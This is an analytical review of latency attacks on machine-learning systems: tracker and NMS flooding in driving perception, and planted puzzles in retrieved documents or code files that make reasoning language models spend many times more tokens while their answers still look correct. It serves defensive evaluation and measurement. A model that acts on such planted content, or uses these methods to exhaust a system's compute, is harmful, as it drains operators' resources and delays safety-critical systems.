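All these results come from altering image files. Xia and colleagues propose putting the pattern on a camera lens as a sticker or projecting it onto a surface in front of the car, but they did not test either method. When they darkened the images by a fifth of the brightness range, the number of candidates fell from 15,505 to 6,132, which removes about 84 per cent of the pairs. A pattern trained on varied brightness still produced 9,555 candidates in the same test. Images from a real camera would also vary in other ways, such as blur, viewing angle and weather.

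They also describe the altered images as virtually indistinguishable from the originals. If the attacker spread the permitted change evenly over the picture, each colour value could shift by about 6 per cent of its range. But people can often see changes that large in smooth areas such as sky, where this attack puts them.

### Do the attacks work outside the original tests?

Monteuuis and colleagues (2025), in *Latency NMS Attacks*, conclude that attacks on NMS are "just fantasy" in their current form. They built a framework, EVADE, to test whether published attacks work in realistic conditions, and applied it to the four with public code: Daedalus, Overload, Phantom Sponges and Beyond PhantomSponges. The study covered 15 YOLO models, 7 hardware platforms and 3 datasets, and used 114 generated sets of attacked images.

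Gu and colleagues report that the attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions or between sizes of the same version, so an attacker would need to know exactly which model a vehicle runs. The universal patterns of Phantom Sponges and Beyond PhantomSponges also failed on a different dataset, even when both datasets contained driving images. Such a pattern might stop working on a new road or with a different camera.

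All four attacks still worked when the researchers converted the same model to another file format. Overload also worked after they reduced the precision of the model's numbers to eight bits, a common way to make a model run faster on small devices.

These failures do not rule out an attack on an unknown detector. Gu and colleagues describe *Steal Now and Attack Later*, a method that collects reusable pieces of attacks and combines them into phantom objects. It produced phantoms on several common detectors and on Google's commercial vision service, without knowledge of the target model, for less than a dollar per image. The results show false detections but do not include measurements of delay on a vehicle's computer.

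Monteuuis and colleagues reached EVADE's conclusion about hardware by calculation. They timed NMS on each platform with different numbers of synthetic boxes, then worked out how many boxes an attacker would need to exceed a time budget of 100 to 500 milliseconds, depending on the application. When NMS ran on a graphics processor, the attacker would need more boxes than the models could produce.

YOLOv5 can pass at most about 25,000 predictions to non-maximum suppression (NMS), while YOLOv8 can pass 8,000, so YOLOv5 can create nearly ten times as many pairs to compare. The difference matters when NMS runs on a CPU, where an attack on YOLOv5 could reach a threshold of 2 seconds but one on YOLOv8 would stay below 500 milliseconds. An operator's exposure may therefore depend on the combination of model and processor.

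The study did not time every attack on every platform, so it does not directly test each published slowdown. It covers only the YOLO family and, as Gu and colleagues note, relies on a single metric. That metric appears to be the number of boxes left after NMS, which is a poor guide to delay because the time NMS takes depends mainly on how many boxes enter it.

The original measurements partly support EVADE. In Xia and colleagues' tests on three desktop cards, no attack took an image past 50 milliseconds, well within a 100-millisecond budget. But the attacks did slow detection, and 41.4 milliseconds would exceed the 30-millisecond limit that Xia and colleagues use for highly automated driving. The Jetson results are harder to reconcile with EVADE. Chen and colleagues' 213 milliseconds exceeds the lower end of EVADE's range but not the upper end. Wang and colleagues also found that latency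 attacks could slow a newer board, the Jetson Orin NX, to 13 images a second, or about 77 milliseconds each. The disagreement is therefore partly about which processor and time budget are realistic.

Gu and colleagues conclude that an amplification factor is specific to a particular combination of attack, model and configuration. They say the original evaluations left out the settings that matter most, including image resolution, the confidence threshold and the limit on candidates. This criticism is too broad, because Overload reports its image size and the maximum number of predictions.

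The designers of the four attacks do not appear to have published a reply. The 2026 Groundswell paper does not cite EVADE, but it retests Phantom Sponges and Overload and shows that both can slow the model they target. Because the patterns were trained for that model, these results do not resolve the objection about transfer.

EVADE also left out DetStorm because its code was not public. This attack uses a projector to create phantom objects in front of a camera. Muller, Song and colleagues (2025), including Monteuuis, developed it in *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*. Gu and colleagues report that it caused delays of up to 8.1 seconds. The EVADE paper argues that DetStorm shares the weaknesses of Phantom Sponges but does not test this.

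Monteuuis's other work also suggests that he is criticizing this kind of attack, not latency attacks in general. He co-wrote *CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), which presents an attack on a system that combines sensor data from several vehicles. On a real-world vehicle testbed, the attack raised processing time to more than 3 seconds per frame, over 90 times the normal time.

Some newer detectors do without NMS, which removes this bottleneck, but their false detections can still overload the tracker, as *TrackFlood* (2026) demonstrates.

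## When does a slower stage cause a missed deadline?

A slower stage causes a missed deadline when it adds more time than the pipeline has to spare. A tracker that normally takes a tiny part of the total time can become forty times slower without causing a miss. In a system that runs close to its limit, a slowdown of 6 per cent can cause misses. Most measurements come from driving software, where researchers have slowed the tracker far more than the detector.

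### Hard, firm and soft deadlines

Engineers classify deadlines by what happens when a result is late. Missing a hard deadline is unsafe, as when a brake command arrives after the car needed it. A result that misses a firm deadline is useless but does no other harm, such as a video frame that arrives after its turn to be shown. A result that misses a soft deadline is still useful, but less so, such as a slow chatbot reply.

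No standard sets one deadline for a vehicle's perception software. Gu and colleagues note in their survey that the acceptable delay depends on the car's speed, its braking distance, how often its sensors report and how its control software works. Researchers often use 33 milliseconds as the deadline, which is the time between images from a camera that records 30 frames per second.

To guarantee that a task meets a hard deadline, an engineer needs to know its worst-case execution time, an upper bound that holds for every permitted input and every possible state of the software, scheduler and hardware. The slowest time measured in a test is not such a bound, even if an attacker chose the inputs, because a slower input may exist. Proving a bound is especially hard on graphics processors, where programs compete for memory and the clock speed can change.

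Engineers can also make the opposite mistake by working out a tracker's worst case from ordinary driving footage. *TrackFlood* points out that this bound is unsafe because an attacker can raise the tracker's workload by changing the image.

### From one stage to the whole pipeline

Suppose a pipeline runs its stages one after another and normally takes time *T*. One stage accounts for a share *f* of that time, and an attack makes this stage take *A* times as long. The other stages still take (1 − *f*)*T*, and the attacked stage now takes *fAT*. Dividing the new total by *T* gives the end-to-end factor:

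(1 − *f*) + *fA* = 1 + *f*(*A* − 1)

If the deadline is *D*, the pipeline misses it when this factor is greater than *D*/*T*. Solving for *A* gives the slowdown that the stage must exceed:

*A* > 1 + (*D*/*T* − 1)/*f*

For example, a pipeline that normally takes 20 milliseconds and has a deadline of 33 milliseconds has 13 milliseconds of slack. A stage that normally takes 6 per cent of the total, or 1.2 milliseconds, would have to take about 11.8 times as long to use up that slack. A stage that normally takes half the total, or 10 milliseconds, would have to take only 2.3 times as long.

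Gu and colleagues, whose survey gives these formulas, add that *A* usually has a ceiling, set for example by a detector's maximum number of boxes. If the stage is still below the threshold at that ceiling, the attacker can't cause a missed deadline. But the attacker may be able to choose which stage to slow. The survey describes AESOP, an attack on a pipeline of several models, which increased computation 2,407-fold when it targeted the route that required the most computation and 117-fold when it targeted the most vulnerable single model.

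The formulas assume the stages run one at a time. Many systems overlap them, so the tracker works on one frame while the detector works on the next. If the detector takes 15 milliseconds and the tracker 5, tripling the tracker's time makes each result 10 milliseconds later but leaves the frame rate unchanged. If the tracker slows any further, it becomes the slowest stage, and the frame rate falls in proportion to the additional slowdown.

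### Why false tracks accumulate

To link detections across frames, a typical tracker takes four steps for every new frame:

1. **Predict.** It estimates where each tracked object should be now, usually from its last position and speed.
2. **Compare.** It scores every existing track against every new detection, for instance by how much their boxes overlap.
3. **Match.** It chooses the set of pairs with the best total score.
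4. **Update.** It moves the matched tracks to their new positions, starts a new track for each unmatched detection and deletes tracks that have gone unmatched for too long.

With *M* tracks and *N* detections, the comparison step computes *M* × *N* scores. The matching step's running time can grow faster, in the worst case with the cube of the larger of *M* and *N*.

Trackers keep an unmatched track for a while, because a pedestrian who walks behind a van will probably reappear. ByteTrack, a widely used tracker, keeps a lost track for 30 frames in its usual configuration. During that time the tracker has to compare the lost track with every new detection.

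Because a tracker keeps lost tracks for several frames before deleting them, false tracks can accumulate even when the detector limits the number of boxes per frame. Suppose the limit is five boxes and the tracker keeps lost tracks for four frames. In a normal scene with two pedestrians, the tracker makes 2 × 2 = 4 comparisons per frame. If an attacker makes five false boxes appear somewhere new in each frame, the tracker soon holds about 20 tracks and makes about 20 × 5 = 100 comparisons per frame. With a limit of 500 boxes and a delay of 30 frames, it would hold about 15,000 tracks and make about 7.5 million comparisons per frame.

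### SlowTrack

*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack designed around this delay. The attack makes false objects appear in one region of the image after another, far enough from existing tracks that the tracker starts new ones. It makes objects reappear in each region before the tracker deletes the older false tracks there, so the tracker keeps those tracks. The attacker needs full knowledge of the detector but not of the tracker's settings.

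The researchers tested four perception systems on two video collections and three graphics cards, a total of 24 combinations. On average, tracking under attack took 454.8 times as long as normal, and the whole pipeline took 29.4 times as long. (The paper reports these as increases of 453.8 and 28.4 times the normal time.) By the end-to-end formula, these averages imply that tracking normally took about 6 per cent of the total time.

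The results behind these averages vary widely. By the same calculation, tracking takes less than 2 per cent of the normal time in one combination and 44 per cent in another. With the FairMOT tracker, tracking became between 1,573 and 2,648 times slower on one video collection, and those results account for about 60 per cent of the 453.8 average. The median of the 24 results is about 236.

Even the smaller slowdowns far exceeded what a 33-millisecond deadline allows. With a simple tracker called SORT on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, the attack raised the pipeline's time per frame from about 21 milliseconds to 1,082. Tracking only had to become about 3.6 times slower to cause a miss, but it became more than 220 times slower. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 15 metres in 1,082 milliseconds.

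Ma and colleagues tested whether such delays cause crashes by running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in a simulator. In one scenario another car changed lanes, and in the other the Apollo car approached a junction with a stop sign. The Apollo car never crashed without an attack, but with SlowTrack's delays it crashed in 76 of 80 runs, or 95 per cent, though one sentence in the paper's introduction gives 70 per cent. It crashed in 20 per cent of runs with delays from Phantom Sponges and 41 per cent with delays from Overload, two earlier attacks on detectors.

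The researchers measured the delays separately and then added them to the simulated car's perception, so these crash rates reflect only the effect of late information. The car might also react to thousands of false objects, for example by braking, but the simulation did not test this. The researchers also ran each combination of tracker and scenario only ten times.

### Does SlowTrack preserve the answer?

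The original paper reports delays and crashes but not tracking accuracy. In *TrackShield*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) measured both delays and tracking accuracy on a Jetson AGX Orin board, running ByteTrack with at most 500 detections per frame. The attack raised the average number of tracks from 20.5 to 1,678 and the tracking time from 3.3 to 139.9 milliseconds. Every frame missed the 50-millisecond deadline. The researchers chose that deadline because the pipeline took about 40 milliseconds without an attack, so it would already have missed a 33-millisecond deadline.

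The attack's results in these tests were far below the worst case. The paper's counting argument implies that this version of the tracker could hold up to 18,600 tracks, about eleven times the average under attack. The attack also failed on one of seven videos, where the number of tracks rose by only a fifth and total time by 6 per cent.

On the main test video, the usual score for tracking accuracy, MOTA, fell from 57.57 to −1,544.08 per cent. MOTA starts at 100 per cent and subtracts false objects, missed objects and identity mix-ups, each as a percentage of the real objects, so it can be negative. The tracker produced 189,508 false boxes in a video with 12,075 real ones, and the number of real boxes it missed rose from 3,860 to 8,263.

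The slightly earlier survey by Gu and colleagues reports that MOTA fell from 57.19 to 1.08. The newer figures are more credible because they follow from the error counts in the same table, whereas a score of 1.08 would require fewer than 12,000 errors in total. By either set of figures, SlowTrack changed the system's answers in this test.

The test did not limit how much the attack could change the pixels, and it used only the part of SlowTrack that raises the detector's confidence. The original attack kept its changes small, so it may reduce accuracy less. But it also works by creating false objects, and the tracker's output is wrong if it includes them.

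### TrackFlood and detectors without duplicate removal

Detectors without non-maximum suppression are trained to give one prediction per object. Of the three that *TrackFlood* covers, YOLOv10 and YOLO26 evaluate 8,400 possible detections in every image, and RT-DETR evaluates 300. Because the number is fixed, these detectors take no longer on a crowded scene than on an empty one.

The attack increases the tracker's workload but not the detector's. It raises the detector's confidence in as many false objects as possible and spreads them over the image, so that the tracker follows each one separately. The attacker has full access to the detector and prepares one pattern of pixel changes for each model in advance. The researchers applied the patterns digitally to 593 frames from KITTI, a collection of driving videos, and timed the system on a Jetson AGX Orin. Detection time stayed within 1 per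 cent of normal in every test.

How much the tracker slowed depended on the perturbation budget, which is the most the attack may change any colour value. The small budget was 8 steps out of 255, or about 3 per cent of the range. The large budget, which the researchers call a stress test, was 32 steps, or about 13 per cent.

Each table cell gives the end-to-end factor at the small budget, then at the large one. Brackets give the percentage of frames that missed a 33-millisecond deadline.

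| Tracker | YOLOv10 | YOLO26 | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteTrack | 1.47 (0) → 6.90 (62) | 1.18 (0) → 3.10 (0) | 1.09 (0) → 1.90 (26) |
| OC-SORT | 2.11 (0) → 13.54 (100) | 1.37 (0) → 5.09 (72) | 1.11 (0) → 2.19 (78) |
| DeepOCSORT | 2.12 (0) → 13.15 (100) | 1.37 (0) → 5.18 (88) | 1.10 (0) → 2.11 (70) |
| BoT-SORT | 1.14 (12) → 3.30 (100) | 1.09 (9) → 2.18 (100) | 1.06 (85) → 1.76 (100) |
| BoT-SORT without motion compensation | 1.57 (0) → 8.21 (95) | 1.24 (0) → 3.67 (0) | 1.09 (0) → 1.94 (31) |

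With ByteTrack, the small budget multiplied total time by 1.09 to 1.47 and caused no missed deadlines. The largest factor in the table was 13.54, for YOLOv10 with OC-SORT at the large budget, where every frame was late. ByteTrack's largest factor was 6.90, and 62 per cent of frames were late.

The slowdown factor alone does not reliably predict whether the system misses its deadline. YOLO26 with ByteTrack became 3.1 times slower at the large budget but missed no deadlines, because it was very fast before the attack. RT-DETR with BoT-SORT became only 6 per cent slower at the small budget but missed 85 per cent of its deadlines. The attack did not cause most of those misses. At an even smaller budget, where the attack added only about 1 per cent to the total time, the same combination already missed 70 per cent.

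BoT-SORT is slow because it estimates how the camera has moved before it matches objects. This motion compensation takes about 12 to 21 milliseconds regardless of the number of detections. It makes the attack's slowdown factor look small, but it also leaves the system less spare time before the deadline.

The detector's speed affects the end-to-end slowdown factor in a similar way. In a separate run at the small budget, ByteTrack became 2.22 times slower behind RT-DETR and 1.59 times slower behind YOLOv10, but the end-to-end factors were nearly equal, at 1.22 and 1.24. RT-DETR takes longer per frame, so the tracker took only about 18 per cent of the total time, compared with 41 per cent for YOLOv10. Differences of this size need caution, because the end-to-end factor for RT-DETR with ByteTrack at this budget varied from 1.05 to 1.22 between runs with different patterns or frames.

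*TrackFlood* does not show that the detector still finds the real objects, because the researchers did not measure accuracy under attack. The paper describes the attacker's goal as delay, not misdetection, but the attack rewards only the number and spread of detections and does nothing to protect the original ones. In the paper's example frame, the number of detections rose from 7 to 40, and the new objects included chairs, umbrellas and a dining table on a road. A system that ignored objects irrelevant to driving would remove some of these before they reached the tracker. The researchers did not test an attack restricted to relevant objects.

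### Projectors, test vehicles and roads

SlowTrack and TrackFlood change image files. An attacker on a street would have to change what the camera sees, and usually can't control the whole picture.

In *SlowPerception*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a projector to create false objects on surfaces near the vehicle. They report an average delay of 2.5 seconds in real scenes across several perception systems and computers. The attack is designed to fill the tracker's internal list with false objects while few of them appear in the tracker's output. It therefore comes closer than SlowTrack to preserving the answer, though the tracker might still fail to follow the real objects.

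The dangerous outcomes in that paper come from simulators, where SlowPerception led to collisions or stop-sign violations in 97 per cent of tests on average. Earlier attacks adapted to the same physical limits led to none. One of these, SlowTrack, caused about a ninth of SlowPerception's delay. SlowTrack's crash rate of 95 per cent therefore depends on delays from digital changes to the whole image, which a projector that covers only part of the scene may not reproduce.

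Two other attacks, DetStorm and CP-FREEZER, also caused delays of several seconds. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, DetStorm's projections increased the number of detected objects by 506 per cent on average. In CP-FREEZER, the attacker puts harmful data in the messages that vehicles send each other, so the attack needs no access to the victim's camera. Every CP-FREEZER attempt on a test system with real vehicles succeeded.

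None of the perception attacks in the survey's comparison was fully tested on the road. Some of the evidence for long delays comes from experiments with real projectors and vehicle hardware, but the evidence for crashes comes from simulation.

### What the vehicle does with a late result

The consequence of a missed deadline depends on the fallback, which is what the system does when a result doesn't arrive in time. For example, the system can continue with the last known positions and speeds. This can work for a frame or two, since objects move little in 33 milliseconds. After 2.5 seconds, a car at 50 kilometres an hour has travelled 35 metres using old information.

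If frames arrive faster than the system can process them, a backlog also builds up. Under SlowTrack, the Jetson took about 176 milliseconds per frame, long enough for a 30-frame-a-second camera to deliver five more. Processing all of them would make each result later than the one before. Dropping most of them keeps the results more recent, but objects then move further between processed frames and the tracker may lose them. According to the survey, the defences tested against AESOP left the pipeline either badly slowed or discarding 96.7 per cent of its data.

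Another option is a safe stop, in which the vehicle halts when it has no recent list of obstacles. Gu and colleagues point out that a delay that would otherwise cause a collision then causes a loss of service instead. The SlowTrack paper describes no such fallback in its simulations, so its crash rate applies to Apollo as the researchers configured it. A car with a working safe stop might crash less often under the same delay, though stopping in fast traffic is also dangerous.

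Gu and colleagues argue in *TrackShield* that timely results are useful even if they are poor, because monitoring software can react to them, whereas a stalled pipeline leaves the vehicle acting on old information. This helps only if the monitor recognises that the results are poor, and a list of detected objects that omits most of the real ones could look like an empty road.

An attacker can also target the fallback itself. If the vehicle stops whenever perception is late, an attacker can block a road or disable a fleet by causing just enough delay to trigger the stop.

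## Why does an accuracy-only evaluation miss these attacks?

An accuracy score depends only on a system's outputs. Two runs with the same outputs get the same score, even if one of them used eighteen times as many tokens. Let *yᵢ* be the correct answer to question *i* and *ŷᵢ* the system's answer. Accuracy over *n* questions is

(1/*n*) Σ *s*(*yᵢ*, *ŷᵢ*),

where *s* is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The formula has no term for tokens, time or energy.

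Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 questions, first with ordinary documents and then with a puzzle planted in those documents. The results below are invented, but the token counts are close to o1's averages in the five-question test by Kumar and colleagues.

| | Ordinary documents | Planted puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 92 of 100 | 92 of 100 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 92% |
| Mean reasoning tokens | 750 | 13,500 |
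| Total reasoning tokens | 75,000 | 1,350,000 |
| Cost at $10 per million tokens | $0.75 | $13.50 |

An evaluator who records only the first two rows can't tell the runs apart. Testing on more questions would make the accuracy estimate more precise but still wouldn't show the difference between the runs.

Most robustness tests have the same gap, even though they are designed to find attacks. The tester alters the inputs and counts an attack as successful only if the prediction changes. An answer-preserving attack is meant to leave the prediction unchanged, so the test counts it as failed even when it slows the model. A model could get a perfect robustness score even if an attack slowed it on every input. Gu and colleagues warn that a monitor of task quality may miss such attacks unless it also tracks signals such as timing, repetition or truncated output.

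### Accuracy and cost can change independently

In *A Panda?*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) measured both accuracy and computation in image classifiers with early exits. Their attack, DeepSloth, changes an image's pixels so that each exit gives nearly equal probability to every class. No exit then reaches the confidence needed to stop, so the image goes through the whole network.

A score called efficacy measures the use of early exits. It is the area under a curve that shows what share of images has left the network by each fraction of the full computation. The score is close to 1 if most images leave very early and 0 if none do. The table shows results for one network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

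| Attack | Efficacy | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 89 |
| Standard attack that aims for wrong answers | 0.85 | 10 |
| DeepSloth | 0.01 | 13 |
| DeepSloth, adjusted to preserve answers | 0.02 | 81 |
| DeepSloth, adjusted to cause wrong answers | 0.01 | 4 |

The standard attack ruined accuracy but made the network slightly faster, because the early exits gave wrong answers with high confidence. DeepSloth ruined both speed and accuracy, cutting accuracy by 75 to 99 per cent of its original value across the networks in the white-box tests, where the attacker knew everything about the model. An accuracy test would catch this attack but would not reveal the slowdown.

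The answer-preserving version of the attack makes the model slightly favour the correct class, so that this class ranks first but stays below the confidence needed to exit early. Accuracy fell by 8 points, while the early exits became almost useless. Hong and colleagues tried this version on only one network and one set of images.

Training a network to resist ordinary attacks can make DeepSloth harder to notice. One network trained this way had an efficacy of 0.61 and an accuracy of 72 per cent on unaltered images. DeepSloth reduced its efficacy to 0.33 but its accuracy only to 70 per cent. The training helped protect both, but it protected accuracy much more, so accuracy no longer gave much warning of the slowdown.

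### Why users and developers may not notice

Kumar and colleagues also tested a planted puzzle on the public ChatGPT interface. With an ordinary document, ChatGPT took 11 seconds to answer a question about the first person on Mars. When the document contained the puzzle, it took 93 seconds, and its answer was again correct and did not mention the puzzle. A user could have found the cause in the reasoning that the interface displayed, but someone who looked only at the answer would probably have assumed the server was busy.

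If the reasoning is hidden, a developer sees at most a higher token count, and a user who pays a flat fee sees only the delay.

An operator who tracks token use can also miss the attack by looking only at averages. If one request in 200 retrieves the planted page and uses 12,804 extra tokens, the average rises by 64 tokens per request and the median hardly changes. That rise is about 9 per cent of o1's baseline of 751, and the operator could easily attribute it to harder questions.

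### When a slowdown lowers the score

Developers can limit how many tokens a model generates, and the limit often covers both the reasoning and the answer. If the reasoning uses up the limit, the model stops before it answers and, as Kumar and colleagues point out, the developer pays for an empty response. A run that needs 13,555 reasoning tokens still has room for an answer under a limit of 20,000 tokens, but under a limit of 8,000 it returns nothing, and an accuracy test marks it wrong.

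Whether an attack changes a system's answers can depend on the token limit. An evaluator who allows more tokens than the live application does may find no loss of accuracy while real users receive blank replies. Zhu and colleagues, for example, ran their open-weight models with a maximum length of 40,960 tokens. Under their attack, which encodes characters in the question, average responses stayed below 18,000 tokens. A tighter limit in a live application might have cut off some of the answers that those tests counted as correct.

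Timeouts have a similar effect. A test with a 60-second limit would count ChatGPT's 11-second answer but reject its 93-second one. Gu and colleagues observe that such limits turn delay into truncated output, dropped video frames or refused requests. The evaluator then sees a lower score but can't tell from it what went wrong. Blank answers can look like ordinary model failures unless the logs record why each run stopped.

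### Scoring a result when it arrives

An ordinary test of an object detector compares its boxes with the objects in the frame it processed, however long the processing took. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) proposed a test that keeps the video running while the detector works. At each new frame, the evaluator compares the detector's latest finished result with where the objects are now.

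Let *tᵢ* be the time of frame *i*, *yᵢ* the true positions of the objects at that time, and *sⱼ* the time when the detector finishes result *ŷⱼ*. For each frame, the evaluator compares *yᵢ* with the *ŷⱼ* that has the largest *j* for which *sⱼ* < *tᵢ*. Streaming accuracy is the usual detection score calculated from these pairs. A late result lowers it because the evaluator uses the older result until the new one is ready.

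For example, suppose a detector draws a perfect box, 100 pixels wide, around a car that is moving sideways. If the car has moved 20 pixels by the time the evaluator checks the box, the overlap is 80/120, or 0.67. If processing takes three times as long and the car has moved 60 pixels, the overlap is 40/160, or 0.25. At a common threshold of 0.5, the same box counts as correct in the first case and wrong in the second.

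The effect was large even without an attacker. On city driving videos recorded at 30 frames per second, average precision (a standard detection score with a maximum of 100) was 38.0 in the ordinary test and 6.2 in the streaming test. Li and colleagues raised the streaming score to 17.8 by tracking objects, predicting their movement and choosing more carefully which frames to process. In a simulation with unlimited graphics processors, the streaming score reached only 20.3.

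Streaming accuracy does not reflect every delay. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) explains that if a detector finishes each frame before the next one arrives, the evaluator always compares its result with that next frame. At 30 frames per second, a new frame arrives about every 33 milliseconds, so processing times of 15 and 24 milliseconds are treated the same. The small YOLOv5 detector takes roughly 15 milliseconds per frame before the Groundswell attack and 24 during it, at the attack's stealthiest setting. The streaming score would fall because the detector missed objects, but not because it was slower.

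The score also depends on the scene. On a street where nothing moves, an old result is as accurate as a new one. *Context-Aware Streaming Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2022) found that the surroundings strongly affect streaming accuracy and used this finding to adjust the system while it runs. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) extended the test to 3D detection and let the evaluator set the timing to match different hardware.

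Researchers have since built similar tests for language models that act in games and other changing environments. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) introduced environments that keep changing while the model reasons. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) points out that many game evaluations pause during the model's response, so delays don't affect the score. If the game keeps running, Mario continues with his last action and may hit an enemy before the model decides to jump. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) describes the same problem in Tetris, where longer reasoning can find a better move but leave too little time to make it.

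*Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) measured the effect by slowing the environment rather than the model. At normal speed, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 8 per cent of 100 difficult real-time tasks with low reasoning effort and 9 per cent with very high effort. Those rates rose to 42 and 57 per cent when the environment ran 64 times slower. In a wider set of real-time tasks, pausing the environment until the model acted raised GPT-6 Luna's pass rate from 6.0 to 29.8 per cent.

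These studies measure ordinary slowness, not attacks. A latency attack should lower scores on such tests, but a model that passes only 9 per cent of tasks can lose at most 9 percentage points. A running clock also adds little to an accuracy test when the environment waits for the agent, as it normally does in coding and most computer use, according to *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026). Evaluators of coding agents therefore have to measure resource use directly.

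### Cost per task on ordinary inputs

Some evaluations publish cost next to accuracy. For example, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, lists cost per task beside models' scores. A cost column in the invented test above would show the eighteenfold increase, but only if someone ran the test with the planted puzzle. Benchmarks normally measure cost on their own questions, without hostile text.

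Token use on ordinary questions is a poor guide to token use under attack. In the nine-model test by Kumar and colleagues, o1 and o3-mini used almost the same number of reasoning tokens on ordinary FreshQA questions, but with the planted puzzle o1 used more than three times as many as o3-mini. A buyer who compared only the ordinary figures would have had no reason to expect the difference. Published figures are still useful as a baseline for a test that includes an attack.

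### How strong is the evidence that answers stay correct?

In the five-question test of OverThink, o1 answered every question correctly under attack. This result is compatible with a model that gets about half of such questions wrong. A model with true accuracy *p* answers all five correctly with probability *p⁵*. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for accuracy starts at 48 per cent, the value of *p* at which this probability is 2.5 per cent.

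Larger tests narrow the range of plausible accuracy. The coding agents passed their tests on all 30 tasks for each type of poisoned file, so the estimated lower limit on their pass rate is 88 per cent. Under attack, o1 answered 100 of 100 SQuAD questions correctly, so the lower limit on its accuracy is 96 per cent. These limits assume that the tasks and questions are a random sample of what users ask.

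Two runs can also have the same accuracy but different answers. In the invented test, the model got 92 questions right in both runs, but eight answers could have gone from right to wrong and eight others from wrong to right. A better test compares the two answers to each question and counts the changes in each direction.

This kind of count also helps distinguish damage from chance. Grok answered all 100 SQuAD questions correctly without the attack and 90 with it, so ten answers became wrong and none became right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all ten would go the same way only about once in 500 tests. GPT-5's fall from 84 to 80 per cent on FreshQA is much weaker evidence of damage. Even if only four answers changed, all four would go the same way by chance in one test out of eight.

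Accuracy on a small benchmark can fall in one evaluation and rise in another. An early version of the paper by Zhu and colleagues reported that o3's accuracy on the 30 questions of AIME 2025 fell from 90 to 83 per cent. The conference version, which averages four responses per question for this model, reports a rise from 83.3 to 87.5 per cent.

The OverThink tests used a language model to grade answers, which introduces further errors. Random grading errors make a real loss of accuracy look smaller. If a judge marks one answer in ten wrongly, a true fall from 90 to 80 per cent looks like a fall from 82 to 74. Correcting the grades by hand reduces this problem if reviewers check the answers marked right as carefully as those marked wrong.

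Gu and colleagues describe two more attacks. DrainCode plants material in the examples that a code generator retrieves, which makes the generator's output 3 to 10 times as long. The other attack targets networks whose units communicate in pulses, and raises the number of operations 1.5 to 2.6 times. The table compares both with the main attacks described so far.

| Attack | What researchers checked | Result | Did answers stay the same? |
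|---|---|---|---|
| OverThink | Claims in answers to factual questions | Accuracy within 5 points, except Grok on SQuAD (100 → 90%) | Mostly |
| Contradictory passages (CODE) | Numerical answers | Accuracy rose in all ten tests | No |
| ExtendAttack, conference version | Maths answers and code tests | Accuracy changed by −6 to +4 points | Mostly |
| DrainCode | Code tests | 95–99% pass rate retained | Mostly |
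| BadThink | Maths answers | Minimal effect on accuracy reported | Mostly |
| ReasoningBomb | Length only | – | Untested |
| Evolved maths problems | Length only | – | Untested |
| Altered tools (Beyond Max Tokens) | Task success together with the long chain of calls | 2–19 points below normal task completion | Unclear |
| Fill and Squeeze | Delay only | – | Untested |
| Attack on pulse-based networks | Each prediction, with and without the attack | At least 98% unchanged | Almost always |
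| DeepSloth | Image labels | Accuracy 89 → 13%, or 81% in the answer-preserving version | No, or mostly |
| Groundswell | Original objects still detected | 18–64% on the small YOLOv5 | No |
| SlowTrack, later test | Tracking accuracy (MOTA) | 57.19 → 1.08% in the survey by Gu and colleagues; 57.57 → −1,544.08% in *TrackShield* | No |
| TrackFlood | Delay only | – | Untested |

The most direct evidence that an attack leaves answers unchanged comes from the attack on pulse-based networks, because the researchers compared each prediction with the one the network made before the attack. Code tests provide less direct evidence, since two programs can pass the same tests and still behave differently on other inputs.

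Recall, the measure used for Groundswell, ignores false detections. An evaluation that also included precision, the share of reported objects that are real, would reveal many of the attacks on detectors, even if it never measured time.

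## How should the slowdown be measured?

An attack's amplification factor depends on which ordinary inputs evaluators use for comparison, which resource they measure and where the system stops generating. Honest evaluators can therefore report very different factors for the same attack.

Gu and colleagues define the factor in two ways. Let *x′* be the attacked input and *M* the cost, such as tokens, seconds or joules. If the attacker made *x′* by altering an ordinary input *x*, as with a planted puzzle, the factor is

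*M*(*x′*) / *M*(*x*).

If no original exists, as when the attacker writes a puzzle from scratch, the denominator comes from a set *B* of ordinary inputs:

*M*(*x′*) / median of *M*(*b*) for all *b* in *B*.

The ordinary inputs should run on the same model and hardware, with the same settings and load, and should resemble the attacked input in task and normal length. The evaluator has to choose them without looking at the attack's results. If an attacked prompt makes the model generate 10,000 tokens and the evaluator compares it with ordinary prompts that also produce 10,000, the measured slowdown factor is 1 however strong the attack is.

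The ratio is undefined when the baseline measurement is zero, for instance when a detector finds nothing on an empty road. Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the absolute change in that case rather than adding a small number to the denominator.

### One attack, three baselines

ReasoningBomb's trained puzzles have no originals, so their factor depends on the comparison set. Liu and colleagues report average response lengths for the puzzles and for three sets of ordinary questions. Dividing the first by each of the others gives these factors for the strongest version of the attack:

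| Ordinary questions | Ten-model average | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 16.2 | 61.6 | 5.5 |
| SimpleBench (everyday reasoning) | 4.4 | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.1 |

Claude looks eleven times as vulnerable as GPT-5 when SimpleQA is the baseline, but GPT-5 looks slightly more vulnerable when the baseline is AIME. The paper's own figure of six to seven times matches a baseline halfway between SimpleQA and SimpleBench, which isn't representative of the questions in either benchmark.

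The baseline also affects estimates of harm. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, attackers who sent 10 per cent of the requests took up 64.3 per cent of the computing time. The average token counts give the same share if everyone else asks SimpleQA questions, but only 33 per cent if they ask SimpleBench questions and 15 per cent if they ask AIME problems.

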